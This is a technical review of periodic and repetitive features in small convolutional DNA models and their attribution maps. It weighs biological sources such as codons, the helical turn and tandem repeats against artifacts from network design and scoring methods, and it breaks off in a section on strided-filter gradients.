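# Periodic and Repetitive Features in Small Neural Sequence Models, and Their Effect on Feature Attribution

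## DNA models, attribution maps and three kinds of periodicity

Biologists train neural networks to predict the results of laboratory experiments from DNA sequence alone, such as whether a stretch of DNA is open or packed away in a given type of cell, or whether a particular protein binds to it. When a network predicts well, researchers want to know why, because the reason may point to biology that nobody has described yet. They look at the network's internal features, which are the patterns its units respond to, and compute attribution maps, which score each letter of the input by its estimated contribution to the output.

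Sometimes the features or the maps repeat at regular intervals. For example, a score may peak every three or ten letters. This periodicity may come from the DNA itself, but the network, the scoring method or the experiment behind the training data can also produce it. Biologists who mistake an artificial pattern for a row of binding sites waste laboratory time, but filtering out every periodic pattern may remove real signals. There is little direct evidence on how often small networks learn periodic features, and some of it is informal. The tools for studying the question are more rigorous, with exact definitions and, in some cases, proofs.

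### From letters to a prediction

Networks take numbers as input, so the usual first step is one-hot encoding, which turns a DNA string of length $L$ into a table $X$ with $L$ columns and four rows, one for each of A, C, G and T. The entry $X_{b,i}$ is 1 if letter $b$ is at position $i$ and 0 otherwise. For example, the string CAT becomes the columns (0,1,0,0), (1,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,1).

A convolutional filter is a small weight matrix $W$, four rows by $k$ columns, that slides along this table. At each position it computes

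$$h_i = \max\Big(0,\; c + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\sum_{b} W_{b,j}\,X_{b,i+j}\Big),$$

where $c$ is a constant and the maximum with zero is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each column of $X$ holds a single 1, so the inner sum just picks out the weight for the letter that is there. The filter adds up $k$ such weights, and the total is high when the letters underneath match the ones that $W$ favours. That makes it a scanner for a motif, a short recurring pattern such as TGASTCA (S stands for C or G), which a protein complex called AP-1 binds. Geneticists had long used the same kind of object, under the name of position weight matrix, to search genomes for binding sites.

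*Basset* (Kelley, Snoek and Rinn, 2016), for example, trained a network to predict, from a 600-letter window of human DNA, the probability that the window is open to proteins in each of 164 cell types. The training data came from DNase-seq, an assay in which an enzyme cuts DNA where it is accessible. The network has three convolutional layers, the first with 300 filters, followed by two fully connected layers. Of those 300 filters, 45% matched a motif in a database of known motifs at the paper's significance threshold, and twelve covered parts or variants of the long binding site of the protein CTCF. Some of the unmatched filters responded to simpler properties, such as stretches of A and T.

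Such matches should be interpreted cautiously, because a first-layer filter need not hold a whole motif if later layers can assemble the pieces. Whether they can depends on filter width, pooling and stride, according to *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*. According to the review by Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, first-layer filters without constraints do not reliably learn motifs, and stable motifs appear only under strong architectural pressure, such as large pooling windows. Filter widths also vary between models. Basset's first-layer filters span 19 letters, while the nucleosome model in *Deep learning architectures for prediction of nucleosome positioning from sequences data* has no filters longer than 5.

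Pooling replaces neighbouring filter responses with their maximum, mean or sum. Max pooling keeps the strongest response in each window, which shrinks the data and makes the result insensitive to small shifts of the motif. In genomics the windows usually do not overlap, so a pool of width 4 leaves one value for every four positions.

The receptive field of a unit is the stretch of input that can affect it. If a filter of width 15 is followed by a pool of width 4 and then a second filter of width 5, each pooled value depends on 15 + 3 = 18 letters. Neighbouring pooled values start 4 letters apart, so the second filter has a receptive field of 18 + 4 × 4 = 34 letters.

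"Small" here means a few layers of this sort. The toy network in *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) has 20 filters of width 15, one max pool of width 50 and two fully connected layers of 200 units, for some tens of thousands of weights. Basset is larger, but Kelley and colleagues could still adapt a pretrained copy to a new cell type in an average of 6.5 hours on a laptop. Genomic and protein language models, by contrast, learn by predicting hidden or upcoming letters in sequences, without experimental labels. Many are transformers, whose attention layers let any position draw directly on any other, and the largest have billions of weights. These larger models are not always better. Nagai and colleagues report that language models pretrained on whole genomes often give less informative representations of human regulatory DNA than models trained on experimental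 measurements.

### Scoring each letter

The output to explain, $F(X)$, must be a single number. Some models predict a whole profile along the sequence, and the way this profile is reduced to one number can change the map considerably.

In silico mutagenesis, or ISM, is the most direct method. It substitutes a letter, reruns the model and records the difference:

$$\Delta_{b,i} = F(X^{\,i\to b}) - F(X),$$

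where $X^{\,i\to b}$ is the same sequence with letter $b$ at position $i$. The result is a table of four rows by $L$ columns. Kelley and colleagues boiled each column down to a loss score, the largest fall in the output that any substitution causes, and a gain score, the largest rise. A high loss score marks a letter that the prediction depends on. The price is three model evaluations per letter, 1,800 for a Basset window. Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, estimated that ISM on their roughly 52,000 training transcripts would take 7 to 22 times as long as a gradient-based approximation that needed a little over one GPU-day.

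ISM can also give zero scores to inputs that matter, which is a particular problem for repeats. Suppose the output is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and both inputs are 1. Switching off either one leaves the output at 1, so each gets a score of zero, even though switching off both would reduce the output to zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call this saturation. Sequences with several interchangeable copies of a motif are prone to it.

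Gradients are cheaper, since one backward pass through the network yields the derivative of $F$ with respect to every input entry at once. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the saliency map for images by taking the largest absolute derivative across a pixel's colour channels. With the four letters in place of the colours this becomes

$$S_i = \max_b \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial X_{b,i}}\right|.$$

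Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to position $i$, and the absolute value discards the direction of the effect. Gradient times input keeps the sign:

$$G_i = \sum_b X_{b,i}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial X_{b,i}},$$

which, on one-hot DNA, is simply the derivative for the letter that is present. It approximates, to first order, how much the output would change if the input went to zero. Both methods inherit the saturation problem, because a flat function has a zero gradient. In the 2016 toy experiment the network had to detect GATA and CAGATG together in 200 letters of otherwise random sequence; in the example that Shrikumar and colleagues display, gradient times input missed the GATA. That is one example on synthetic data, though the mechanism behind it is general.

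The remaining two methods get round flat spots by comparing the input with a baseline, a reference input $X'$ that stands for the absence of signal. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes it as an uninformative input, such as a black image, to which the model gives a score near zero. Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input:

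$$\mathrm{IG}_{b,i} = (X_{b,i} - X'_{b,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(X' + \alpha (X - X')\big)}{\partial X_{b,i}}\, d\alpha .$$

The scores satisfy a property called completeness,

$$\sum_{b,i} \mathrm{IG}_{b,i} = F(X) - F(X'),$$

so the map is a division of the change in output among the letters, with nothing left over. Their own test case shows the gain over plain gradients. Let $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at the input is zero. Along the path the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, and the integrated score is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change.

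DeepLIFT, the method in both papers by Shrikumar's group, works with finite differences and a single backward pass. For each unit it takes the difference $\Delta$ between the unit's activation on the input and on the reference, and it assigns contributions that obey the same accounting rule, here called summation-to-delta: $\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t$ for a target $t$. A multiplier $m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = C_{\Delta x \Delta t}/\Delta x$ plays the part of a derivative. Across a linear layer the multiplier is the weight. Across a nonlinearity $y = g(x)$ the Rescale rule sets it to $\Delta y/\Delta x$. Multipliers then chain backwards from layer to layer,

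$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}\, m_{\Delta y_j \Delta t}.$$

For the same $f$, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 while its output goes from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is ½ and the total contribution is again 1.

The methods are closely related. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives exactly gradient times input when the reference is zero and the activation functions pass through the origin. The main objection to DeepLIFT, raised by Sundararajan and colleagues, is that the chain rule does not hold for finite differences in general, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. Integrated gradients avoids this problem, and they proved that it is the only method that integrates gradients along a path from baseline to input and gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable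 roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews this and later similar results, and fairly points out that each one fixes the class of methods and the path beforehand.

Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the inputs. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline zero and inputs 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while a method that averages over the order in which the inputs switch on gives each half. Both sum to the correct total, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective. Redundant inputs also lower each other's scores. In the 2016 paper, a sigmoid output (one that levels off at 1) moves from 0.5 to 1 when one strong input is on, and that input scores 0.5. If a second, equally strong input is added, each scores 0.25. The paper suggests explaining the sum that enters the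 sigmoid instead.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning and Explainable AI*, found no agreed guideline for choosing a baseline. DNA has no obvious neutral input like the black image used as a baseline in vision. *Genome-wide nucleotide-resolution model of single-strand break site reveals species evolutionary hierarchy* (2022) fills every column with 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the approximate frequencies of A, C, G and T in human DNA. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje got sensible results both from background frequencies and from averaging over several shuffled copies of the input. Shuffling keeps the letter counts but breaks up most repeats, so any repeat in the real sequence becomes part of the difference that the scores must account for. A baseline of constant frequencies has no repeats. Choosing a baseline is therefore, in effect, also a choice about how the attribution map treats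 periods.

### Three meanings of "periodic"

"Periodicity" refers to three separate things in this literature. The first is a periodic feature, whose activation rises and falls at a regular interval along the sequence, so that $h_i \approx h_{i+p}$ for some period $p$. The second is a repeat-matching filter, whose weights spell out a repeat such as CACACA. Basset's filters for A and T stretches are repetitive in this second sense, which concerns what a unit responds to rather than where it responds.

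A filter's weights can be repetitive without its activation being periodic, and vice versa. A CACACA filter sliding along a tandem repeat of CA (the unit CA copied several times in a row) matches all six letters at one position, none at the next and six again at the one after, so its activation has period 2. On ordinary DNA, the same filter is mostly inactive and its activation has no period. A GATA filter has no repetition in its weights, but it responds periodically where GATA sites are evenly spaced. So neither a logo of a filter's weights nor a periodic activation on one chosen sequence is enough to determine whether the feature is periodic.

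A circular feature concerns the geometry of a representation. The network encodes some quantity $n$ as a point on a circle,

$$n \mapsto \big(\cos(2\pi n/T),\ \sin(2\pi n/T)\big),$$

so that values one period $T$ apart coincide. Position within a codon, the three-letter unit that specifies an amino acid, would give three points 120 degrees apart. If the quantity is position in the sequence, each coordinate of the circle is also a periodic feature. If it is something else, such as the day of the week in a language model, nothing need repeat along the input. Detecting a circle requires looking at several units together, and a single unit's activation can at most hint at one.

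The clearest case in a trained sequence model comes from Valencia and Hendrix, whose network separates protein-coding RNA from noncoding RNA. Many of its internal frequency filters developed a band at a period of three letters, and one attention head's weights, averaged over many coding transcripts, were periodic downstream of the start codon. This is good evidence of periodic features in the first sense, but weak evidence about ordinary small convolutional networks, because Valencia and Hendrix designed the filter layer around a Fourier transform specifically to detect the three-letter period.

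### Finding a period in a track

An attribution track is a list of scores $a_1, \dots, a_L$ with mean $\bar a$. Its autocorrelation at lag $k$ measures how well the track lines up with a copy of itself shifted by $k$ letters:

$$r(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L-k}(a_i - \bar a)(a_{i+k} - \bar a)}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}(a_i - \bar a)^2}.$$

For the twelve scores 1,0,0,1,0,0,1,0,0,1,0,0, the autocorrelation is about −0.42 at lag 1, −0.46 at lag 2, 0.75 at lag 3, 0.5 at lag 6 and 0.25 at lag 9. A period shows up as peaks at one lag and its multiples, in this case 3, 6 and 9. The peaks here shrink at longer lags only because fewer pairs of positions overlap.

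The Fourier spectrum asks instead how much of the track a wave of each frequency can account for:

$$P(m) = \left|\sum_{i=1}^{L} (a_i - \bar a)\, e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i}\, m i/L}\right|^2, \qquad m = 1, \dots, L/2$$

(the upright $\mathrm{i}$ is the imaginary unit). Bin $m$ corresponds to a period of $L/m$ letters. The twelve scores above have all their power in bin 4, which corresponds to a period of 12/4 = 3 letters. In a 600-letter window, a three-letter period falls in bin 200 and a ten-letter period in bin 60. The squared magnitude does not depend on where the wave starts, so one can average the spectra of many sequences even when their peaks do not line up, whereas averaging the raw tracks would flatten the peaks.

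The spectrum and the autocorrelation can both mislead. The spectrum is the Fourier transform of the autocorrelation, up to treatment of the ends, so a peak in one doesn't independently confirm a peak in the other. Sharp spikes every ten letters also produce power at periods of 5 and 3.3 letters, but these harmonics don't indicate additional rhythms. Short tracks blur nearby periods. In a 200-letter track, adjacent frequency bins correspond to periods of 10 and about 10.5 letters, and it takes roughly 2,000 letters to tell these apart comfortably. Taking absolute values, as saliency does, can also change the period. For example, a track that repeats 1, 0, −1, 0 goes from period 4 to period 2.

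A peak also needs to be compared with the spectra of other signals. Early gene finders ran Fourier analysis on the DNA letters, because uneven codon usage gives coding sequence a three-letter period. The same analysis works on the letters, a layer's activations, the attribution track and the experimental signal, and a period that appears in one but not another is a clue to where it entered. Running the network on random DNA, or the attribution method on an untrained network, provides a further check.

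### Candidate sources

The first possible source of periodicity in an attribution map is the DNA itself. Besides codons, DNA contains tandem repeats. The double helix also makes a full turn about every ten and a half letters, which can favour certain letters at that spacing where DNA bends around proteins.

The second kind of periodicity comes from the network and the scoring method. Non-overlapping pooling windows divide the sequence at regular intervals, and max pooling passes the gradient back only to the position with the highest value in each window. Nagai and colleagues also point out that the gradient of a DNA model has components that correspond to no possible sequence, because each column of a real sequence encodes exactly one letter, and that these components appear as noise in the attribution map. Noise alone has no period, but a program such as TF-MoDISco, which clusters high-scoring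 windows into motifs, can still pick up its patterns.

The assay can also introduce bias. ATAC-seq, a common test of DNA accessibility, uses an enzyme called Tn5 that inserts into open DNA, more often at some sequences than others. A model trained on ATAC-seq data can learn this bias along with the biology, and its attribution map would then accurately reflect the model but misrepresent the cell. Analysts can partly correct for the bias, but many similar distortions remain poorly characterised.

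Transformers can also predict a letter in a repeat by looking up the matching position in another copy in the input. This in-context copying makes repeats easy to predict whatever their biological role. A convolutional network cannot copy between repeats that lie farther apart than its receptive field, so a repeat effect in a large language model is not, by itself, evidence about small convolutional networks.

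## The view that periodicity is in the DNA

DNA itself has regular patterns, so a network that learns a periodic feature may be detecting a real one. The case for this view is strongest where biologists know what causes the period and can measure it without a network.

### The three-letter period

The period of coding sequence is the best understood. According to *Periodicity of DNA in exons* (exons are the parts of a gene that stay in the finished messenger RNA), it comes from uneven letter composition, because a given letter is more common at some codon positions than at others. Suppose G has frequencies $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ at the three positions. In a coding stretch of $L$ letters with codons in random order, the expected Fourier power of G at a period of three letters is

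$$\frac{L^2}{9}\left(f_0^2 + f_1^2 + f_2^2 - f_0 f_1 - f_1 f_2 - f_0 f_2\right),$$

plus a chance contribution that grows only in proportion to $L$. The bracket is zero if the three frequencies are equal and positive otherwise. For made-up frequencies of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 and a stretch of 600 letters, the formula gives 1,200 and chance adds about 120. Even a modest imbalance therefore produces a clear peak within a few hundred letters.

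This does not depend on the order of the codons. The simulations in *Periodicity of DNA in exons* likewise keep the codon frequencies of real species but place the codons at random.

Besides their Fourier-based model, Valencia and Hendrix tried ordinary transformer encoders, which have no built-in preference for any period. Attribution maps from these models still showed a strong three-letter period. However, Valencia and Hendrix report this in only one sentence, and the transformers were never competitive, so the evidence is preliminary.

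Valencia and Hendrix also shuffled the codons inside coding regions, leaving the start and stop codons in place. Predicted coding potential fell much further than when they shuffled the untranslated regions on either side. Each letter keeps its codon position when whole codons move, so the Fourier power at period 3, taken over the shuffled stretch, stays exactly the same. They describe the shuffle as likely to disrupt the three-letter period, but this can't be true of the period as a whole. The fall in score must come from changes to codon order or more local patterns. The experiment therefore shows that the models depend on the content of coding regions, but not that they depend on the period.

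*ContiTE*, a model that predicts how efficiently cells translate a messenger RNA into protein, provides more direct evidence that a codon-sized layout helps prediction. It scans the coding region with a filter three letters wide that moves three letters at a time, so each step can cover one codon. A version that moved one letter at a time did worse in all 13 tissues, with an average drop in correlation of about 0.06. This supports the biological importance of the three-letter unit, though the designers built in the unit, so the network did not have to learn it. A fixed three-letter step can also impose its own grid, which is a reason to interpret periods in such a model carefully.

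### One turn of the helix

The helix's 10.5-letter turn matters most where DNA bends tightly, such as in a nucleosome, the basic packing unit of the genome. There, 147 letters of DNA wrap 1.7 times around a core of histone proteins. The pairs AA, AT, TA and TT fit best where the helix's minor groove (the narrower of its two grooves) faces the core, and CC, CG, GC and GG fit best where it faces outwards. The groove faces the core once per turn, so the preferred pairs also recur once per turn.

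Gaffney, McVicker and colleagues (2012), in *Controls of Nucleosome Positioning in the Human Genome*, looked for this pattern in seven human cell lines. They used MNase, an enzyme that cuts mainly in the linker DNA between nucleosomes, and sequenced the remaining DNA. From 3.6 billion fragments, they took the roughly 130 million that were exactly 147 letters long, lined them up and counted how often each pair of letters occurred at each position. All 16 pairs showed a period of 10 letters.

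This could be an artifact, because MNase prefers to cut at certain sequences and every fragment begins and ends at a cut. To correct for this, Gaffney and colleagues simulated fragments by sampling the genome at random and keeping a subset in which the four-letter strings at the fragment ends were as frequent as in the real data. The simulated fragments reflected the enzyme's preference but not the positions of nucleosomes. Dividing the observed pair frequencies by the simulated ones left the 10-letter period almost unchanged.

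The correction covers only the four letters at each end, so it could miss a broader preference of the enzyme. But the same period appeared with a second enzyme, DNase I, which nicks DNA where the minor groove is exposed. Its nicks recurred every 10 letters along the same fragments, with an offset of two or three letters between the strands that fits the shape of wrapped DNA. The pattern continued into the linker DNA. Gaffney and colleagues took this to mean that a nucleosome often sits at slightly different places in different cells, shifted by multiples of 10 letters. To test this, they located nucleosome centres in four cell lines and found that centres in the other three lines clustered at multiples of 10 letters from those positions. They also cite chemical mapping in yeast, which found the same offsets without using MNase. Together, these results are strong evidence for the period, and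 none of them depend on a neural network.

The evidence is weaker for any single sequence, because the pattern is an average over millions of fragments and may not describe a particular nucleosome. The pattern also became much fainter with reads from only one end of each fragment, which locate the nucleosome less exactly. A network trained on such data might miss a real period.

Networks trained on DNA flexibility also produce a helical period. *DNAcycP2* trained models on loop-seq, an assay that measures how readily short pieces of DNA, each carrying a biotin tag, close into loops. Predictions along the yeast genome rose and fell about every 10 letters. However, the peaks moved with the tag, and models for two tag positions three letters apart gave curves offset by about three letters. The period comes from the helix, but the position of the peaks depends partly on the assay, so a peak does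 not necessarily mark a flexible spot.

### Repeats that proteins bind

A filter that matches CACACA may have learned a real biological signal, because such repeats affect how transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on or off, bind to DNA. *Short tandem repeats bind transcription factors to tune eukaryotic gene expression* (2023) found that these proteins bind the repeats directly. Repeats changed the proteins' affinity for DNA and their apparent rate of binding by about 70-fold, and they affected binding energy more than many mutations to the preferred motif did.

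The explanation is statistical. A protein can sit on a piece of DNA in many positions, and the total affinity is proportional to a sum over all of them,

$$Z = \sum_i e^{-E_i/kT},$$

where $E_i$ is the binding energy at position $i$ (lower means tighter) and $kT$ is the thermal energy. Suppose that a good motif adds 1,000 to this sum, an unrelated position adds 1 and a position that partly matches adds 40. With 50 unrelated positions around the motif the total is 1,050. If the surrounding DNA is a CA repeat and every second position is a partial match, the total is 2,025, so affinity nearly doubles although the motif has not changed. These numbers are invented, but the paper reports that statistical mechanics of this kind predicts its measurements well.

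A convolutional network can represent this easily, since summing a CACACA filter's responses along the repeat approximates summing the weak binding sites. In that case, both the repetitive filter and its periodic activation correctly describe how the protein binds. *Short tandem repeats bind transcription factors to tune eukaryotic gene expression* also used neural networks to confirm the effect in living cells as well as with purified proteins.

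In separate work on the fruit fly protein Engrailed, *Eukaryotic transcription factors can track and control their target genes* similarly found that long tracts of imperfect repeats strongly increased the protein's affinity for the regulatory regions of its target genes. The paper compares these regions to antennas, because hundreds of medium-strength sites keep the protein loosely attached near the gene.

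Repeats are also distributed non-randomly. In *Short tandem repeats delineate gene bodies across eukaryotes*, Reinar, Krabberød and colleagues (2024) scored 5.1 billion ten-letter windows around 25 million genes from 1,270 species, and found a shift in repetitiveness close to genes in every genome. Within genomes, differences in repetitiveness between genes correlated with the genes' functions. Repeats are therefore useful to any network that has to recognise regulatory DNA, but these findings do not show that each repeat has a function. A network could use a repeat as a sign that a gene is near, and a high attribution score for the repeat would then reflect a real correlation but not a cause.

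Repeated units can be much longer than CA. Near the centromere of human chromosome 12, Gaffney and colleagues found more than 400 nucleosomes evenly spaced about 187 letters apart, across about 76,000 letters. The DNA there consists of imperfect tandem repeats with periods of about 188 or 377 letters. The pattern did not appear in simulated reads or ordinary genome sequencing, so it does not come from the sequencing or from errors in placing reads. A network with a receptive field of a few dozen letters could not connect one copy to the next, but it could respond to the same short piece in each copy and so produce a regular row of peaks.

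These periods are local, and none dominates the genome. *Context dependent prediction in DNA sequence using neural networks* trained networks to predict a letter from its surroundings and recorded the probability they gave to the correct letter at each position. Fourier analysis of these probabilities over stretches of one million letters found no frequency that stood out. Patterns appeared only after pooling the power of about a thousand neighbouring frequencies, and shuffling the probabilities removed them. The length of the stretches probably explains much of the lack of a clear peak, because a periodic segment of 150 letters, about the size of an exon, spreads its power over roughly 1,000,000/150 ≈ 6,700 frequency bins. A flat spectrum over a million letters is therefore weak evidence against a short periodic region.

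### BPNet and the spacing of Nanog sites

*Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) makes the most detailed case for a real period in a trained convolutional network. The network, BPNet, was trained to predict the binding of four transcription factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) in mouse embryonic stem cells. The data came from ChIP-nexus, an assay in which antibodies pull out a protein together with its DNA and an enzyme then trims the DNA back to the edge of the protein. This locates binding far more precisely than the usual ChIP-seq assay, which omits the trimming. The training, tuning and test sets together held 147,974 regions of 1,000 letters each.

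The first layer has 64 filters of width 25. Nine more layers follow, each with 64 filters of width 3 whose inputs lie further apart in every layer, with gaps that double from 2 letters to 512. Each output position can therefore depend on 12 + (2 + 4 + … + 512) = 1,034 letters on either side. There is no pooling, which rules out one way for a network to create a period. For each protein and DNA strand, the model predicts both the shape of the binding profile and the total number of reads, and the loss has a term for each:

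$$-\log p_{\text{mult}}(k \mid p, n) + \lambda\,\big(\log(1+n) - \log(1+\hat n)\big)^2.$$

Here $k$ lists the observed reads at each position, $n$ is their total, $p$ is the predicted shape, $\hat n$ is the predicted total, and $p_{\text{mult}}$ is the probability of the observed reads if they fell at random according to $p$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. On held-out chromosomes, the model located the peaks about as well as a repeat of the experiment. It predicted the totals much less well, with a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.94 between replicates.

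To interpret the model, Avsec and colleagues first had to reduce a whole profile to one score per letter. They used DeepLIFT to find the contribution $c_{j \to is}$ of input letter $j$ to the output at position $i$ on strand $s$, and averaged with the predicted profile as weights,

$$C_j = \sum_{i,s} p_{is}\, c_{j \to is},$$

so that positions where the model predicts strong binding count for more. Their baseline was an input of all zeros, which they chose because its scores agreed best with in silico mutagenesis. TF-MoDISco then picked out seqlets whose scores beat those of shuffled sequences, extended them to 70 letters, aligned them and clustered them. Each cluster has two summaries. One holds the frequency of each letter at each position, and the other, the contribution weight matrix, holds the average contribution score. Scanning the maps with the second kind of summary gave 241,005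 motif sites.

For Nanog, the contribution weight matrix had A and T letters at regular intervals on either side of the main motif. A Fourier analysis of the scores around Nanog sites gave a period of 10.5 ± 0.3 letters, which matches one turn of the DNA helix. The frequency summary had no such pattern, so A and T are not unusually common at those positions, but they add to the prediction when they occur there. The protein's preference is therefore periodic, although the average sequence around its sites need not be.

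Avsec and colleagues also tested the trained model on artificial sequences. They put one Nanog motif into random DNA, added a second at varying distances and recorded the predicted change in binding. A nearby second motif increased predicted Nanog binding, and the size of the increase varied periodically with distance. A Sox2 motif had a similar effect on Nanog. Random DNA has no period of its own, so the model had learned a rule about spacing rather than just reproducing repeats in its input.

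The best argument that the rule reflects biology comes from comparing the model's predictions for the four proteins. Sox2 sites, Oct4-Sox2 sites and sites for another protein, Zic3, all showed the helical period when the model was predicting Nanog, but not when it was predicting the other proteins. All four predictions use the same convolutional layers and scoring method, so if either had produced the period, it should have appeared in the maps for the other proteins too. Five models trained on different subsets of the data gave the same result.

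The spacing of Nanog sites in the genome also fits this view, since they tend to lie at multiples of about 10.5 letters from each other. This evidence is not fully independent of the model, because Avsec and colleagues found the sites by scanning the model's contribution scores, and periodic scores could favour sites at periodic distances. The binding measurements are a better check. In nearly 9,000 data points from Nanog pairs, the signal was higher on average at the preferred distances. That signal came from the experiment, although the model still determined which pairs were included.

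At least two mechanisms are possible. Proteins a whole number of turns apart sit on the same face of the helix, where they can touch and help each other bind. Alternatively, Nanog may bind DNA still wrapped in a nucleosome, where only the outward face is free. Avsec and colleagues leave both open.

### What the CRISPR mutations tested

Avsec and colleagues also tested BPNet's predictions in the laboratory. At one place on mouse chromosome 10, they used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two letters in either a Sox2 motif or a Nanog motif about 120 letters away. They grew three independent cell lines for each mutation and repeated the ChIP-nexus experiment.

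| Prediction | Result at the edited site |
|---|---|
| The Sox2 motif is needed for Sox2 binding | Sox2's footprint disappeared |
| Sox2 helps Nanog bind | Without the Sox2 motif, Nanog binding almost vanished nearby and fell at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog does not help Sox2 bind | Without the Nanog motif, Sox2 binding did not noticeably change |
| A Nanog site supports Nanog binding around it | Without the Nanog motif, the surrounding periodic binding fell |
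| Nanog prefers sites whole helical turns apart | No test, since the edits changed no distances |

The first four results are good evidence that the model found working motifs and got the direction of the Sox2–Nanog relationship right, at least at this one site. Testing the spacing rule requires a different experiment. Inserting five letters between two Nanog sites would put them on opposite faces of the helix, and inserting ten or eleven would bring them back to nearly the same face. If the rule is right, the five-letter insertion should weaken binding more than the longer one, even though the longer one moves the sites further apart.

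### Spacings that come from copied DNA

A regular distance between motifs can be common in the genome without having any function. Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that copy themselves into new places. If a retrotransposon contains two binding sites, each copy has both at the same distance. After thousands of copies, that distance looks like a strong preference even though it arose only once.

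Avsec and colleagues found this effect throughout their data. TF-MoDISco returned 51 motifs, of which 18 were more than 40 letters long and nearly identical from one site to the next. Most of these overlapped known repeat elements. Of the most frequent 1% of distances between all pairs of motifs, 83% lay in one family of retrotransposons, the remains of ancient viruses. They concluded that an overrepresented fixed distance is not a reliable sign of a functional arrangement.

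The contribution scores helped to separate the two cases. In a retrotransposon, the letter frequencies show a long stretch of shared sequence, but the scores highlight only the shorter parts that predict binding. Some of the strongest helical patterns for Nanog did come from retrotransposon motifs, but retrotransposons probably do not explain the Nanog result. Copying one element produces one fixed distance, whereas Nanog's preferred distances recur at every turn of the helix and the pattern holds in all orientations.

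### Would a small network learn these patterns first?

There are good reasons to expect a small network to learn short periodic patterns early, but this has not been tested directly. Avsec et al. and Valencia and Hendrix examined finished models and did not track the order in which features appeared during training.

To detect a period, a unit's input must include at least one letter and the letter one period later, so a filter of width 5 is wide enough for codons and CA repeats. A full turn of the helix needs about 11 letters. Basset's 19-letter filters can cover that, while a network with filters too short for this has to combine several layers.

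The rest of the argument is about how often the network meets each pattern. A 60-letter CA repeat gives a 19-letter filter 42 positions at which it lies entirely inside the repeat, whereas a single binding site gives it one good alignment. Training also pushes the weights towards repetition. The gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ for one weight of a filter is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{b,j}} = \sum_i \delta_i\, X_{b,i+j},$$

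where $\delta_i$ is the error signal that reaches the filter's output at position $i$. Inside a repeat with period $p$, the input satisfies $X_{b,i+j+p} = X_{b,i+j}$. Columns $j$ and $j+p$ of the filter therefore receive the same update from every position where the filter lies inside the repeat, and the weights drift towards a repeating pattern. The same thing happens whether the repeat binds a protein or merely tends to occur near genes, so even a filter that a network learns early need not reflect a function.

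One result from Valencia and Hendrix fits this argument. Their model trained only to classify RNA as coding or noncoding had a clearer three-letter band in its filters than the model that also had to predict the start of the protein. The classification-only model responded weakly to lost start codons and premature stop codons, which should matter a great deal, and it had a lower F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall), 0.911 against 0.961. It seems to have relied on an easy periodic cue. However, this result compares two training tasks, not early and late stages of training.

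The Nanog result is evidence against early learning, at least for helical spacing. Avsec and colleagues found that adding layers to BPNet, which lengthened its receptive field, improved its predictions of profile shape for all four proteins, and most for Nanog, the protein with the helical period. They suggest that earlier methods missed the period partly because they could not use enough surrounding sequence. The extra layers may have helped in some other way, since the comparison measured overall accuracy. Still, the argument for early learning is more convincing for codons and short repeats than for spacing between binding sites. A direct test would be to train small networks on sequences with both planted repeats and planted motifs, save them at intervals, and record which kind of filter appears first.

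## The view that the network creates the periodicity

A network can produce a regular pattern from a sequence that has none. Many networks apply their filters only at every second or third position, or keep only the strongest of several neighbouring responses. Either step divides the input into a fixed grid. Letters at different places in the grid influence the output by different amounts, so a map of influence repeats at the grid's spacing. This effect follows from simple arithmetic, and researchers have documented it well in image networks. There is much less evidence that it explains periodic maps in trained DNA networks.

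### Uneven overlap

A filter's stride is the distance it moves between applications. Suppose a filter of width 5 and stride 2 slides along a track of numbers $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ (leaving the four letters aside for now). Its windows cover positions 0–4, 2–6, 4–8 and so on. Three windows cover position 4 and two cover position 5, and the count keeps alternating between 3 and 2 except near the ends.

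The gradient inherits these counts. The filter's outputs are $y_m = \sum_{j=0}^{4} w_j\,x_{2m+j}$. If $g_m$ is the gradient of the final output $F$ with respect to $y_m$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_m g_m\, w_{i-2m},$$

where $w_j$ counts as zero outside the filter. An even position collects $w_0 + w_2 + w_4$ and an odd position collects $w_1 + w_3$. If every weight and every $g_m$ equals 1, the gradient is 3, 2, 3, 2, and every second letter looks half as important again as its neighbours.

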